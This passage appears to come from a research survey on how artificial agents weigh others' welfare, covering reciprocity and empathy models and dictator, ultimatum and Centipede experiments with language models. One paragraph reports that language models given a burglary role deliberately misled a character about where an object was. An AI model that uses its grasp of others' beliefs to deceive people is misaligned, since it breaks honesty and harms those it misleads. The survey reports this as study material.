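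A robot could instead learn how partial to be, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose for machines in general. Under external alignment, its partiality would depend on whom it values while it learns. If it values only its user, it copies her weights, including any prejudice against people outside her group. If it values everyone equally, it adopts the average of their weights, which may still be partial because most people put their own families first.

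## Weights learned from how others behave

A designer who sets an agent's weights by kinship or group can't foresee which colleague will cheat or which stranger will be generous. An agent that watches how others act can adjust the weights itself, mainly to protect itself from exploitation. The agent with a fixed λ of 0.6 kept cooperating while its partner took 5 points a round, but an agent whose concern fell after the first few defections would have stopped. The results depend heavily on what the agent measures, and some natural choices have odd consequences.

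### Concern for those with similar fortunes

Chen and Wang (2019), in *Reaching Cooperation using Emerging Empathy and Counter-empathy*, started from the example of hunting in groups. They argue that empathy grows among hunters who succeed and fail together, while competition for the same resources produces the opposite. Their agent therefore cares about another agent to the extent that the two have recently earned similar rewards:

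λ_ij = 1 − 2 · d_ij

Here d_ij is the root-mean-square gap between the two agents' recent rewards, with rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weight λ_ij is 1 if their rewards have been identical, 0 if the gap is half the full range, and −1 if one agent has had the maximum and the other the minimum. Chen and Wang call a negative weight "counter-empathy" and link it to envy and gloating. The agent adds λ_ij times the other's reward to its own.

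The agent learns in an *adversarial bandit*, a problem in which it repeatedly picks from a fixed set of actions whose payoffs may change in any way, for example because other agents are learning too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the rescaled payoffs are 0.6, 0, 1 and 0.2. Chen and Wang's agents looked back over two rounds. If the same thing happened in both, the formula gives these values:

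| In the last two rounds | λ | Agent's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Agent defected, partner cooperated | −1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Agent cooperated, partner defected | −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Both defected | 1 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 |

The agent therefore does best by cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. In the experiments, two such agents soon settled on cooperation, while two ordinary learners mostly defected. An ordinary learner paired with one of the new agents also came to cooperate after a long time. When a partner switched from always cooperating to always defecting, the agent began defecting too, but it adapted more slowly than when a defector began cooperating.

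Chen and Wang also tested the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers to divide 10 points and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. A self-interested responder gains by accepting any positive offer, so ordinary learners usually settled on very unequal splits. Two of the new agents settled on equal ones, because the formula gives the responder a reason to refuse unequal offers. If the proposer offers 1 point and keeps 9, λ is −0.6, so accepting is worth 0.1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = −0.44 to the responder and refusing is worth 0. The proposer's concern for the responder does less to produce fairness. An equal split has a utility of 1 for the proposer, but so does keeping everything, because the λ of −1 then multiplies a payoff of 0.

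In a third test, two strong and two weak agents chose hunting partners. A strong pair earned 6, a weak pair earned 2, and a mixed pair earned 4. Ordinary learners paired strong with strong, while the new agents formed mixed pairs, which earned the same total but divided it more evenly.

The weight depends on the agents' rewards, so their conduct affects it only indirectly. For example, two agents that have just defected against each other have a λ of 1. An agent that is doing well puts a negative weight on one that is doing badly, whatever the reason, so a busy delivery robot would count the rescue of a robot stuck in a grating as a loss. The agent must also see everyone's rewards, which Chen and Wang call a critical obstacle to using the method in real systems.

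### Gifts for unexpected help

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, made conduct count directly. Their agent, LASE, compares what a partner did with what it expected the partner to do, and gives the partner a share of its own reward if the action turned out better for it than expected. The share is

w_ij = (Q_i(what j did) − average of Q_i over what j might have done) / ((N − 1) · (best Q_i − worst Q_i))

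Q_i is agent i's estimate of its own future reward given everyone's actions, and N is the number of agents. The average weights each of j's possible actions by the probability i assigned to it, and the best and worst values are those j could have caused with everyone else's actions unchanged. Dividing by N − 1 keeps the agent from giving away more than it has. If the result is negative, the share is zero.

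A gift moves reward from one agent to another, so the group's total doesn't change. Each agent then learns to maximise what it has left after giving and receiving. Unlike the weight in the general form, w_ij here is the share of i's reward that j receives. This gives j a reason to care how i does, as with the warehouse robots that shared rewards along ties.

LASE predicts a partner's actions with a *perspective-taking module* made of two neural networks. The first takes the agent's own view of the scene and the partner's identity, and estimates what the partner sees. The second, trained on the agent's own experience and rewards, predicts what an agent with that view would do. Training adjusts the first network so that the predictions match the partner's real actions, with a small penalty when the estimated view departs from the agent's own. The method is a form of self-reference, and its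 training rule closely resembles EMOTE's.

### Why reliable kindness earns little

With two players, the formula becomes very simple if single-round payoffs replace Q. An example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, in which the agent predicted that its partner would cooperate with probability p.

1. If both cooperate, the agent gets 3 points. It expected 3p, so the partner's action was worth 3(1 − p) more than expected. The partner could have made a difference of 3 points, so the share is 3(1 − p)/3 = 1 − p.
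2. If the agent defects and the partner cooperates, the agent gets 5 points. It expected 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, so the surplus is 4(1 − p). The partner could have made a difference of 4 points, so the share is again 1 − p.
3. If the partner defects, the agent gets less than it expected, so the share is zero.

A partner that cooperates gets 90% of the agent's reward if the agent had predicted a 10% chance of cooperation, 10% if it had predicted a 90% chance, and nothing if it had been certain the partner would cooperate. If the predictions are accurate, a partner that cooperates in 10% of rounds and one that cooperates in 90% both receive an average share of 9% per round.

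Kong and colleagues derive the same 1 − p in an appendix. They present the largest gift as realistic because people feel particularly happy when someone they thought unkind helps them. They also describe the method as giving more to those who contribute more, which is hard to reconcile with a formula that gives a perfectly reliable contributor nothing.

This limits how much cooperation the gifts can support. In the paper's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 1, mutual defection earns 0, and if only one defects, the defector gets 1.2 and the cooperator −0.2. Suppose both agents cooperate with probability p and predict this correctly. Against a cooperator, an agent that cooperates keeps a share p of its point and receives 1 − p of its partner's, for a total of 1. An agent that defects gets 1.2 but gives away 1 − p of it, leaving 1.2p. Against a defector, cooperating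 earns −0.2 + 1.2(1 − p) = 1 − 1.2p, and defecting earns 0. Cooperating therefore earns 1 − 1.2p more than defecting in both cases, so defecting is the better choice once p passes 0.83. With payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, in the same order, the threshold is 0.67.

The trained agents did somewhat better than this, cooperating about 93% of the time, perhaps because they underestimated each other. Self-interested learners, by comparison, ended up defecting.

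### LASE in larger games

Kong and colleagues then tested LASE in four games on small grids, training each method five times.

| Game | Agents | The dilemma | How LASE did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coingame | 2 | Any coin earns 1, but taking one of the other's colour makes the other lose 2 | Escaped mutual defection, below the group-reward learners |
| Clean Up | 4 | Cleaning the river benefits everyone and earns nothing | Escaped mutual defection, below the group-reward learners |
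| Stag Hunt | 4 | A hare earns 1 alone; a stag earns 10, split between at least two hunters | Close to the maximum total of 20 |
| Snowdrift | 4 | Clearing a drift earns every agent 6, but the one that clears it loses 4 | Close to the maximum total of 120 |

The group-reward learners could each see everyone's total reward and maximised it. They beat LASE in every game except the Stag Hunt, where an agent leaves after its first catch and misses the rewards from later catches. They therefore put off hunting, often until it was too late to catch a stag together. In a larger version of Clean Up with eight agents, LASE earned a total of 56.5, against 20.8 for inequity-averse agents and 0.1 for self-interested ones.

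The perspective-taking module contributed less than its role in the design suggests. When Kong and colleagues replaced its predictions with the assumption that partners act at random, total rewards fell only slightly, and gifts were larger in all four games. With two players and two actions, this simpler version always gives a cooperating partner half its reward, so partners don't receive less for being reliable.

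In one run of Clean Up, a single agent did all the cleaning and ate no apples, but it received the most gifts, which narrowed the gap between it and the others. LASE scored 0.80 on a measure of equality that is 1 when all agents have the same reward, compared with 0.50 for the group-reward learners. Some other learners scored higher, including self-interested ones with 0.82, but their total reward was very low.

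Kong and colleagues also put one LASE agent in Clean Up with three partners that followed fixed rules. It gave the most to the partner that always cleaned, less to one that acted at random, and the least to one that only went for apples. This seems to contradict the two-player result, since a partner that always cleans should be easy to predict. But the penalty for reliability may be small in such games, because LASE predicts single steps, such as moving left or up, which can remain uncertain even when the partner's purpose is obvious.

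Finally, the researchers placed one LASE agent with three self-interested learners. LASE's gifts led one of the learners to clean, while LASE and the other two ate the apples. When a group-reward learner took LASE's place, it did all the cleaning and got nothing. The two groups earned similar total rewards.

LASE recalculates its shares at every step, so what the paper calls a "social relationship" can change from one move to the next. In Coingame, the shares varied more than three times as much when the agent had to guess its partner's view as when it could see that view. Kong and colleagues suggest smoothing the shares over time, since human relationships are fairly stable.

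### Valuing those who share one's values

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, let an agent's concern depend on what kind of agent it thinks the other is. Their *Bayesian Reciprocator* has the utility

U_i = R_i + Σ B_ij · R_j (summing over every other agent j)

where R is each agent's payoff and B_ij is the probability, in i's view, that j has this same utility function. The weight on another agent is therefore a degree of belief, between 0 and 1. The comparison covers only how agents value others' welfare, so a Reciprocator that likes chocolate can fully value one that likes liquorice.

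Suppose a player can give up 1 point so that another player gets 3, or keep the point. For a Reciprocator with belief B, giving has a utility of 3B − 1 and keeping has a utility of 0, so it gives if B is above one third. B starts at 0.5, so it gives to a stranger. In general, it gives when B is above the points it would lose divided by the points its partner would gain. The surer it is of its partner, the more points it will give up to provide the same benefit.

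The other possible types in the simplest version are a selfish player, who values only their own payoff, and an altruist, who values everyone's payoff equally. Each starts with a probability of 0.25. The Reciprocator updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, allowing for the chance that a player took an action by mistake. Suppose two players, Alice and Bob, each make the wrong move 5% of the time. Bob is a Reciprocator, and his beliefs about Alice depend on what has happened:

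| What Bob has seen | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Alice keeps | 9% | 86% | 5% |
| Alice gives | 66% | 2% | 33% |
| Bob keeps by mistake, then Alice keeps | 66% | 33% | 2% |
| Bob keeps by mistake, then Alice gives | 9% | 5% | 86% |

When Alice keeps her point without provocation, Bob concludes that she is probably selfish. When she keeps it after Bob has kept his, the same action counts in her favour, because a Reciprocator would also keep her point in response.

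Bob's belief in Alice is 66%, so he gives. If Alice is a Reciprocator, she had lowered her belief in him to 9% after his mistake, but his gift raises it back to 50%, and she gives again. The mistake has led to one act of retaliation, instead of the long series that tit-for-tat can produce.

### Beliefs about beliefs

To judge Alice's action, Bob needs to know what she believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her. Models like level-k stop this nesting after a few levels, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues object that this approach takes a lot of computation and makes beliefs unstable.

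In their solution, Bob assumes that Alice's beliefs about him are those of an outsider who saw only the events that he and Alice both saw. Since these events are the same for both of them, one set of beliefs can represent what Alice thinks, what Bob thinks Alice thinks, and every further level.

This matters most when there is a third player. Kleiman-Weiner's thesis, *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (2018), illustrates how one player can draw different conclusions from another's action depending on what both have observed about a third. Suppose Alice refuses to help Carl. If she and Bob both saw Carl cheat someone, Bob can read her refusal as fair. If only Bob saw it, he can't assume she refused for that reason, so he lowers his opinion of her.

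The method needs a separate set of beliefs for each group of players that has observed something together. When all events are private or all are public, the number of sets grows in proportion to the number of players. In the worst case, when each event has a different audience, ten players could require 1,024 sets.

### Evolution by imitation

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested whether Reciprocators would spread in a population. In each generation, one player copied another, with higher earners more likely to be copied, and occasionally a player changed type at random. The main tests used ten players and a "Game Generator" that drew new costs, benefits and options for every decision. This excluded strategies such as tit-for-tat, which need options labelled "cooperate" and "defect".

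With errors in 2.5% of actions, selfish players were the most common type in the long run if each pair met only once or twice, and Reciprocators were the most common if each pair met three or more times. This makes sense because a Reciprocator loses points to a selfish stranger at first and needs later meetings with other Reciprocators to make up the loss. With nine meetings, Reciprocators stayed ahead of selfish players until errors affected about 30% of actions. At higher error rates, Reciprocators needed longer games to stay ahead because each action revealed less.

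Reciprocators could also succeed when no pair met twice, if enough of their actions were public. When all actions were public, reciprocators withstood error rates above 20% in players' actions, but selfish players took over once observers misread 7.5% of actions. Misreadings do more damage because each player assumes that the others saw what it saw, so a player who misread an earlier action may mistake a justified refusal for a selfish one.

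In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with 100 players, the Reciprocator competed with fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, more forgiving variants and extortionate strategies. It was the most common type under nearly all the settings tested, and the population earned more with it than without it. The cooperative fixed strategies broke down completely when the error rate exceeded 10%, while the Reciprocator still led at two to three times that rate.

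These results are strong, but the Reciprocator had an advantage because its list of possible types contained exactly the types in the tournament, so it never met an unfamiliar one. Changing the initial probability of its own type made little difference, but that is a milder test than leaving a rival off the list. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake a Reciprocator's behaviour without becoming one. However, a self-interested player that planned ahead could behave like a Reciprocator until the last meeting and then keep its point. The tournaments did not include this kind of deception because their selfish players considered only the current decision.

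### The recognised altruist

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe the Reciprocator as a "parochial cooperator" that values only those it recognises as its own type. An unconditional altruist is a different type, so once the Reciprocator is certain that a player is one, its utility function gives that player's payoff no more weight than a selfish player's.

Suppose Alice is an altruist, and she and Bob have each given once. Bob's belief that she is a Reciprocator is 66%. If they only ever choose whether to give up 1 point so the other gets 3, and nobody makes a mistake, his belief stays near that level and he keeps helping her, because altruists and Reciprocators act alike. But suppose Alice can then give up 4 points to give Bob 5. A Reciprocator in her position would refuse unless her belief that Bob is also a Reciprocator were above 80%. Alice values his points as much as her own, so she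 gives. Because she was more generous than a Reciprocator would have been, Bob's belief that she is one drops to about 10%, and he now helps her only if she would gain more than ten times what he gives up.

In the simulations, Reciprocators took longer to recognise altruists than selfish players. Public actions made altruists easier to recognise, because everyone could see them giving to players known to be selfish. One reason to withhold help from unconditional givers is that they help selfish players to prosper, but Bob stops valuing Alice even if there is no selfish player for her to support.

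An agent could avoid this by responding to how much weight the other gives it, whether or not their utility functions match. Qi, Wang and Powell (2023), in *The evolution of reciprocity based on welfare tradeoff ratios*, study agents that infer this weight from behaviour. They suggest that people may have evolved to infer it because they don't know exactly how much others give up to help or hinder them. A favour that required no sacrifice is weak evidence of concern, so an observer unsure of the sacrifice does better to infer the weight from many actions than to copy the last one. An agent that matched the weight it inferred would value Alice highly, because she values it highly.

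### Concern learned by reinforcement

LASE and the Reciprocator evaluate individuals. *A computational theory of learning moral weights* (Spiteri, Maier and Lieder, 2026) proposes that people learn how much weight to give others' welfare the same way reinforcement learners learn the value of an action. When someone takes another person's welfare into account, the weight on that person rises if the outcome is better than expected and falls if it is worse.

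In its simplest form, such a rule would be

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (outcome − expected outcome)

*How Markets Teach Us to Care about Strangers* (Spiteri, 2026) uses the example of buying a used bicycle from a stranger online. The numbers here are invented. The buyer gives strangers a weight of 0.30, expects the deal to be worth 2 and has a learning rate of 0.02. If the deal turns out to be worth 4, the weight rises to 0.34. If the seller keeps the money and sends nothing, the buyer ends up with −6 and the weight falls to 0.14.

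Like LASE, this rule responds to surprise, but it treats reliable partners better. Good deals stop adding to the weight once the buyer expects them, but the weight doesn't fall, whereas under LASE the gift shrinks. But the weight applies to a kind of person, so one dishonest seller reduces the buyer's concern for innocent strangers of the same kind.

The theory aims to explain why people in societies that rely more on markets tend to be more generous to strangers. Spiteri cites a study of 15 small-scale societies where people who depended more on markets gave more to an anonymous stranger. In another study, researchers dropped nearly 1,000 stamped letters in 188 Italian towns. People posted more of them in towns where a larger share of the population worked, whether the name on the letter was Italian or foreign. Simulated learners reproduced both patterns.

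The simulations show only that the mechanism could produce these patterns. Much of the result follows from the set-up, because the simulated markets rewarded cooperation with strangers and the other environments rewarded exploitation. Richer or better-governed towns might also have both more workers and more helpful residents. An experiment by Peysakhovich and Rand, which Spiteri cites, provides more direct evidence. People placed in a setting that rewarded cooperation became more generous, including towards new people in new situations, while those placed in one that rewarded defection became more selfish. This fits the theory, though a simple habit of cooperating would also explain it.

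### Empathy or reciprocity

Kong and colleagues call LASE's way of adjusting its gifts a form of cognitive empathy. A critic could argue that an agent that gives to those who have helped it is repaying them, which requires no concern for their welfare.

The critic seems to be right about LASE. Its formula measures what the other does for the agent and leaves out the other's own gains and losses. The agent's objective is its own reward after gifts. A robot stuck in a grating can do nothing for a passing LASE robot, so it receives no gift, even if its battery is draining quickly. A partner that has just been helpful gets the same share whether it is starving or already has more than it can use. The perspective-taking module estimates another's view, which is part of cognitive empathy, but only to predict actions.

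The Reciprocator is a harder case because the other's payoff is part of its utility. In the first section's example, an agent can give up 2 points to free a stuck robot, which gains 10. A Reciprocator with a belief of 0.5 would stop for a stranger in this case, but would drive on if the robot gained only 3. It would stop even if the two were never going to meet again, unlike a self-interested agent that cooperates only to secure future favours. By Albarracin and colleagues' definition, the Reciprocator has empathic concern for as long as its belief lasts.

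Defenders of conditional concern can point out that human empathy is conditional too. Kong and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Singer and colleagues reporting that people's neural responses to others' feelings depend on how fairly they think those others have behaved. If a woman loses her empathy for a friend who stole from her, few people would say she has none for her other friends. On this view, the purpose of the concern is what matters. A friendship may begin with an exchange of favours, but if one friend later sits up all night with the other in hospital, she does so for the other's sake.

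The critic can accept this and still object to the conditions on the Reciprocator's concern. The Reciprocator loses sympathy for an altruist who has harmed nobody, as well as for a thief, because its concern depends on whether the other is the same kind of agent, regardless of kindness or need. The theory of learned moral weights is less definite about whom the learner comes to care about, because that depends on what counts as a good outcome. If the outcome is the learner's own profit, the learner comes to care about people who increase it. But Spiteri and his colleagues expect concern to grow when people attend to how their actions affected others and empathise with them, which would make the others' welfare part of what the learner responds to.

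An experiment could separate repayment from concern by varying how much help a partner needs while keeping its past behaviour the same. An agent that only repays would give the same amount each time, while one with concern would give more when its partner needed more. LASE would fail this test, and the Reciprocator would pass it as long as it still believed its partner would reciprocate.

A designer can make part of an agent's concern unconditional. Suppose a robot gives everyone a weight of 0.25 and adds more for partners that reciprocate, as in the commonsense moral theory. It would free any robot from the grating, because that needs a weight of only 0.2, but it would refuse to give up 1 point to give 3 to a known defector, because that needs a weight of more than a third. The robot could still lose points to a partner that faked emergencies, so it would need to check whether the partner's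 wheel was really stuck.

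## Empathy in agents built on language models

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Companies train these models further to follow instructions, and developers connect them to software that lets them send messages, buy things or control a robot. Nobody writes a utility function for such an agent, so researchers have to estimate from its behaviour how much weight it gives to others.

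A language model controlling a delivery robot could send a kind message to another robot stuck in a grating, correctly infer that the stuck robot's battery is draining, and still drive on. Researchers therefore need separate measures of how empathic a model's text sounds, how well it infers what others think, and what it gives up to help them.

### How empathic the text sounds

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared chatbots' replies to patients with those of doctors, nurses and other staff. In 13 of the studies, raters judged a chatbot significantly more empathic. The two exceptions were in dermatology. The reviewers pooled results from a slightly different set of 13 studies and found a difference of 0.87 standard deviations, which gives a reply from ChatGPT (versions 3.5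 and 4) about a 73% chance of being rated above a professional's.

The raters only read text, and none of them were the patients who had asked the questions. All but one study used an unvalidated measure, often a single question. Length also seems to matter. In a study of plastic surgery, ChatGPT's full replies scored higher than the professionals' replies, but its brief replies did not score significantly differently from the professionals'. Howcroft and colleagues also cite an experiment on emotional-support chats in which AI-assisted replies lost their advantage once people learned that AI had been involved. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, varied both the real author of each reply and who readers believed had written it, to separate these influences.

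As with EMMA's annoyed face, better ratings would still not measure empathic concern, because a chatbot gives up nothing by writing warmly. A chatbot that sold its patients' details to advertisers could get the same ratings as one that kept them private. Lim and Yalçin (2026), in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, note that language models learn empathic dialogue from huge amounts of text, without the theories of empathy that guided the designers of earlier virtual characters.

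### Inferring what another believes

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, gave three language models a simple scenario in which the model and a man called Bob had seen the same object in different places. When asked where Bob thought the object was, all three models answered correctly every time.

The researchers also used a story that gave the model the goal of stealing a valuable object, which Bob, a burglar, also wanted to steal. When Bob asked which room it was in, the models pointed him to the wrong room in 74% to 100% of cases. This shows that a model can represent Bob's beliefs correctly and still mislead him, which is consistent with the earlier argument about prediction and concern. It does not show what the models would do without being assigned such a role.

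Developers can also make this inference a separate step. In a typical *theory-of-mind module*, the model first writes down what the other agents probably believe and will do, then uses these notes to choose an action. To test the module, researchers can have the same agents play a game with and without it and compare how often they cooperate.

The result of such a test can be hard to interpret. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) point out in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* that an agent may cooperate because it cares about its partner, because it expects a favour in return, or because it has misjudged the partner. The Centipede Game illustrates the problem. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave it to eight language models in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*. Two players take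 turns, and on each turn the player can either pass or take 75% of the pot, which ends the game and leaves the other player 25%. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn, for up to six turns.

A player who takes on the first turn gets 30 points and leaves the partner 10. If the partner would take on the second turn, passing would earn the player only 20, so a self-interested player takes. But if a theory-of-mind module predicts that the partner will pass, the player does better by passing and then taking 90 on the third turn. The module thus raises cooperation even when the player has no concern for the partner.

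To measure concern, researchers have to hold fixed the player's prediction of what its partner will do. If the partner is certain to take on the second turn, passing on the first loses the player 10 points and gains the partner 50, so passing requires a weight w on the partner's points above 0.2. Abels and colleagues held predictions fixed in their own games by telling each model the exact rule its partner followed.

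### What an even split reveals

In the simplest dictator game, one player freely divides a sum of money with another. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models play this game, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most usually split the money evenly. When they didn't, they tended to give away more than half, although a small Qwen model more often kept the larger share. People give away about 28% on average.

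An even split reveals little about w, the weight on the other's payoff, even though it looks generous. Every dollar the player gives up is worth one dollar to the recipient, so an agent with w below 1 should give nothing, one with w above 1 should give everything, and one with w equal to 1 should be indifferent between all divisions. A dislike of being ahead predicts an even split if its strength, β, is above 0.5. A rule such as "always share equally" might also produce one, and the model could follow that rule without considering the recipient.

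Some researchers have estimated language models' inequity aversion from the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse an offer. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reports that language models showed a stronger aversion than people to getting more than the other player, and a weaker aversion to getting less. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports values for Google's Gemma model of β = 0.542 for aversion to getting more and α = 0.454 for aversion to getting less.

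The first value fits a model that shares equally. The second, α = 0.454, is doubtful because the same source reports that Gemma accepted any positive offer. Under the usual formula, a responder accepts a share x of the money only if x is at least α/(1 + 2α). A responder with an α of 0.454 should therefore refuse anything below about 24%, and one that accepts every positive offer should have an α close to zero.

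The results also depend on the game. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen gave more than people did in the dictator game but contributed less in a public goods game, while DeepSeek gave more than people did in both. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) estimates a "Kantian" motive alongside α and β, since a model could cooperate on principle without giving any weight to its partner's payoff.

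### Estimating one weight from choices

To estimate the weight itself, researchers need choices in which the partner gains more or less than the model gives up. Suppose a model can give up 2 points so that its partner gains some number of points G. With a share λ on the partner's outcome, giving changes the model's utility by

λ × G − (1 − λ) × 2

In this invented example, the model refuses when G is 4 and gives when G is 8. The softmax rule, here with a temperature of 1, turns each change in utility into a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the two choices gives the likelihood of each candidate value of λ:

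| λ | Chance of refusing at G = 4 | Chance of giving at G = 8 | Both choices | Probability after both choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 29% |

The last column assumes the three values were equally likely at the start. If the model makes the same pair of choices five times, the probability of λ = 0.3 rises to 87%.

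Abels and colleagues use this method with a fuller model of behaviour. Their utility function has a share like λ, a weight on the gap between the players and a weight on environmental outcomes. They also allow for a language model that discounts later rewards, sometimes looks only one round ahead, tends to repeat its last action, or occasionally chooses at random. Without these allowances, a language model that contributes little because it doesn't plan ahead would look selfish.

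One study tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B on 15 standard or newly designed choice tasks, such as dividing tokens between oneself and someone else. It also tested them on three social dilemmas of one to five rounds, with 500 randomly generated scenarios for each. In one dilemma, the model had 10 tokens per round and decided how many to contribute to a public good.

When the models had no instructions about what to value, all three weighted their partner's payoff about equally with their own in the choice tasks (λ of about 0.5) but gave it almost no weight in the three dilemmas (λ close to zero). Concern about inequality was near zero in both kinds of test. In the last round of the public goods game, Muse Glimmer and Qwen kept a lot for themselves and left their partner little, while the weights from the choice tasks predicted a more balanced result.

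A low λ did not always harm the partner. In one game, both players could lose their money if they contributed too little, so even a self-interested player had a reason to contribute. In another, overusing a shared resource reduced the player's own return. Researchers who counted only how often the models cooperated in these two games could have mistaken self-interest for concern for the partner.

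The gap between the two tests is a serious problem for anyone using a standard test to predict how an agent will treat others. But it doesn't prove that the models have no concern for people. Their partner in the dilemmas was a script whose rule they could read, and a model might give less weight to a script's earnings than to a person's. The three models are also mid-sized, and larger ones may behave differently.

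### Instructions about oneself and labels for the partner

Instructions can considerably change the weight (λ) a model gives to its partner's payoff. The average λ in the dilemmas was 0.05 when Abels and colleagues told models to value only their own payoff, and 0.93 when they told them to value only their partner's. An inability to act on concern therefore does not explain the near-zero weights found without instructions.

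Saponara and colleagues gave each model social value orientations measured in people who had played the Centipede Game. Models with a more prosocial orientation were generally less likely to take the pot. But they were slightly more likely to take it on the final turn of one version, which makes sense because passing then left both players with nothing.

At any orientation, the models also tended to take more often as the game went on. The size of the payoffs could explain this, because if the partner is certain to take next, passing requires a weight above 0.2 on the first turn, 0.43 on the second and 0.69 on the fifth.

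The instructions brought the models closer to human behaviour, cutting the average error by 25% in the version of the game that could end with nothing and by 36% in the one that could end with an equal split. But in the first version, a player that chose at random still resembled people more closely than six of the eight models did. When Saponara and colleagues measured the models' orientations without assigning one, the answers changed with the type of prompt and the order of the options. They conclude that a model can make choices that suit a stated orientation without having a stable one of its own.

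Similar instructions affected play in Port of Mars, a game about sharing resources. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) reports that players with the most prosocial orientation used noticeably fewer harmful "dirty" cards, and that more selfish players were likelier to request more than they offered in a trade.

These instructions change the character the model is supposed to play. Testing whether its weighting depends on the relationship requires changing how the partner is described. A researcher would keep every payoff the same, call the partner a friend, stranger, rival, human or AI system, and estimate the weight λ for each label. Suppose λ is 0.45 for a friend and 0.35 for a stranger. If rewordings that keep the meaning of the stranger prompt produce values from 0.25 to 0.50, the difference could easily come from the wording. Even a reliable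 difference might only reflect a pattern in the model's training text, where people favour their friends, so the researcher would also have to check whether it appeared in an unfamiliar task where the model's own payoff was at stake.

### Wording and familiar games

The wording of a prompt can affect how generous a model is. Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin". Several models also became more generous under DeepSeek's long *system prompt* (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). To limit such effects, the researchers wrote ten neutral versions of each request and ran each version ten times. This shows how much the answers vary, but each model also had to sort its own free-text replies into amounts kept and given, which could introduce errors.

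Changing the number of rounds in a game can have a large effect on a model's behavior. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) studied trust games, in which one player sends money that the other may partly return. In one case, a version of Claude playing a selfish character sent 20% of its money in a single-round game, 66% in a repeated game and 18% in a repeated game with a probabilistic ending.

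Mood can also change how much a model gives. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering gave more in the dictator game after researchers induced sadness, while models without such reasoning responded less consistently. The recipient's need had not changed, so the extra giving is weak evidence of concern for the recipient.

A model may also misunderstand the game. Saponara and colleagues gave eight models the comprehension test from the original Centipede experiment, and three had an overall success rate below 23%. *LLM economicus?* describes a simple check, in which researchers confirm that a model can calculate each player's payoff before they interpret its choices as preferences.

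A model's familiarity with a test is harder to control. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) notes that a well-known set of dictator games is almost certainly in the models' training data. Simple recall cannot explain all the answers, because the models differed. Llama-3-70B seemed more selfish, while GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek leaned towards the highest total payoff. But a model that has not memorised the published results may still recognise a test of generosity and give the answer people approve of.

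A model is unlikely to have seen the exact combination of payoffs, rounds and partner in the randomly generated scenarios of Abels and colleagues. λ is lower in these scenarios than in the standard tasks, as one would expect if familiar tests made models look kinder. However, public goods games are famous too, so familiarity is probably not the whole explanation.

As another kind of control, *General Social Agents* (2025) compares agents whose instructions mention efficiency, self-interest and inequality with agents whose instructions mention taxidermy, swimming and a television show. If both groups matched human choices equally well, the social motives would not explain the first group's match.

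### Changing what happens inside the model

Researchers can also intervene directly on the computations that produce a model's choices. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. In the dictator game, it gave away 46.4% of the money by default, 49.1% when the prompt called it generous and 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish. They used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activity into separate features that are easier to interpret, to find the 2,048 features that best distinguished the generous condition from the selfish one.

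The researchers then kept the generous prompt but replaced some of these features with their values from the selfish condition. Replacing features that were more active in tasks requiring step-by-step reasoning had the largest effect, reducing giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing a random group of the same size, drawn from features they had not linked to either type of task, reduced it by only 0.6 points. Features associated with words such as "split", "equal" or "zero" had a much larger effect than those associated with emotional words.

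Zhang and colleagues combined the features into a single direction and pushed the model's activity along it. In a trust game, pushing towards generosity raised the average amount sent from 16.4% to 43.2%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 2.8%. The same pushes barely changed the model's answers to three reasoning puzzles, so they did not simply make it produce larger numbers.

This is good evidence that something inside the model influences giving across several games. It is less clear whether it acts like a weight on the other player's payoff. In the ultimatum game, pushing the model towards generosity also raised the smallest offer it would accept. Refusing an offer leaves the other player with nothing, so an agent that cared more about that player should accept smaller offers. The direction therefore seems closer to a preference for equal treatment than to empathic concern.

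### Training a model to represent others like itself

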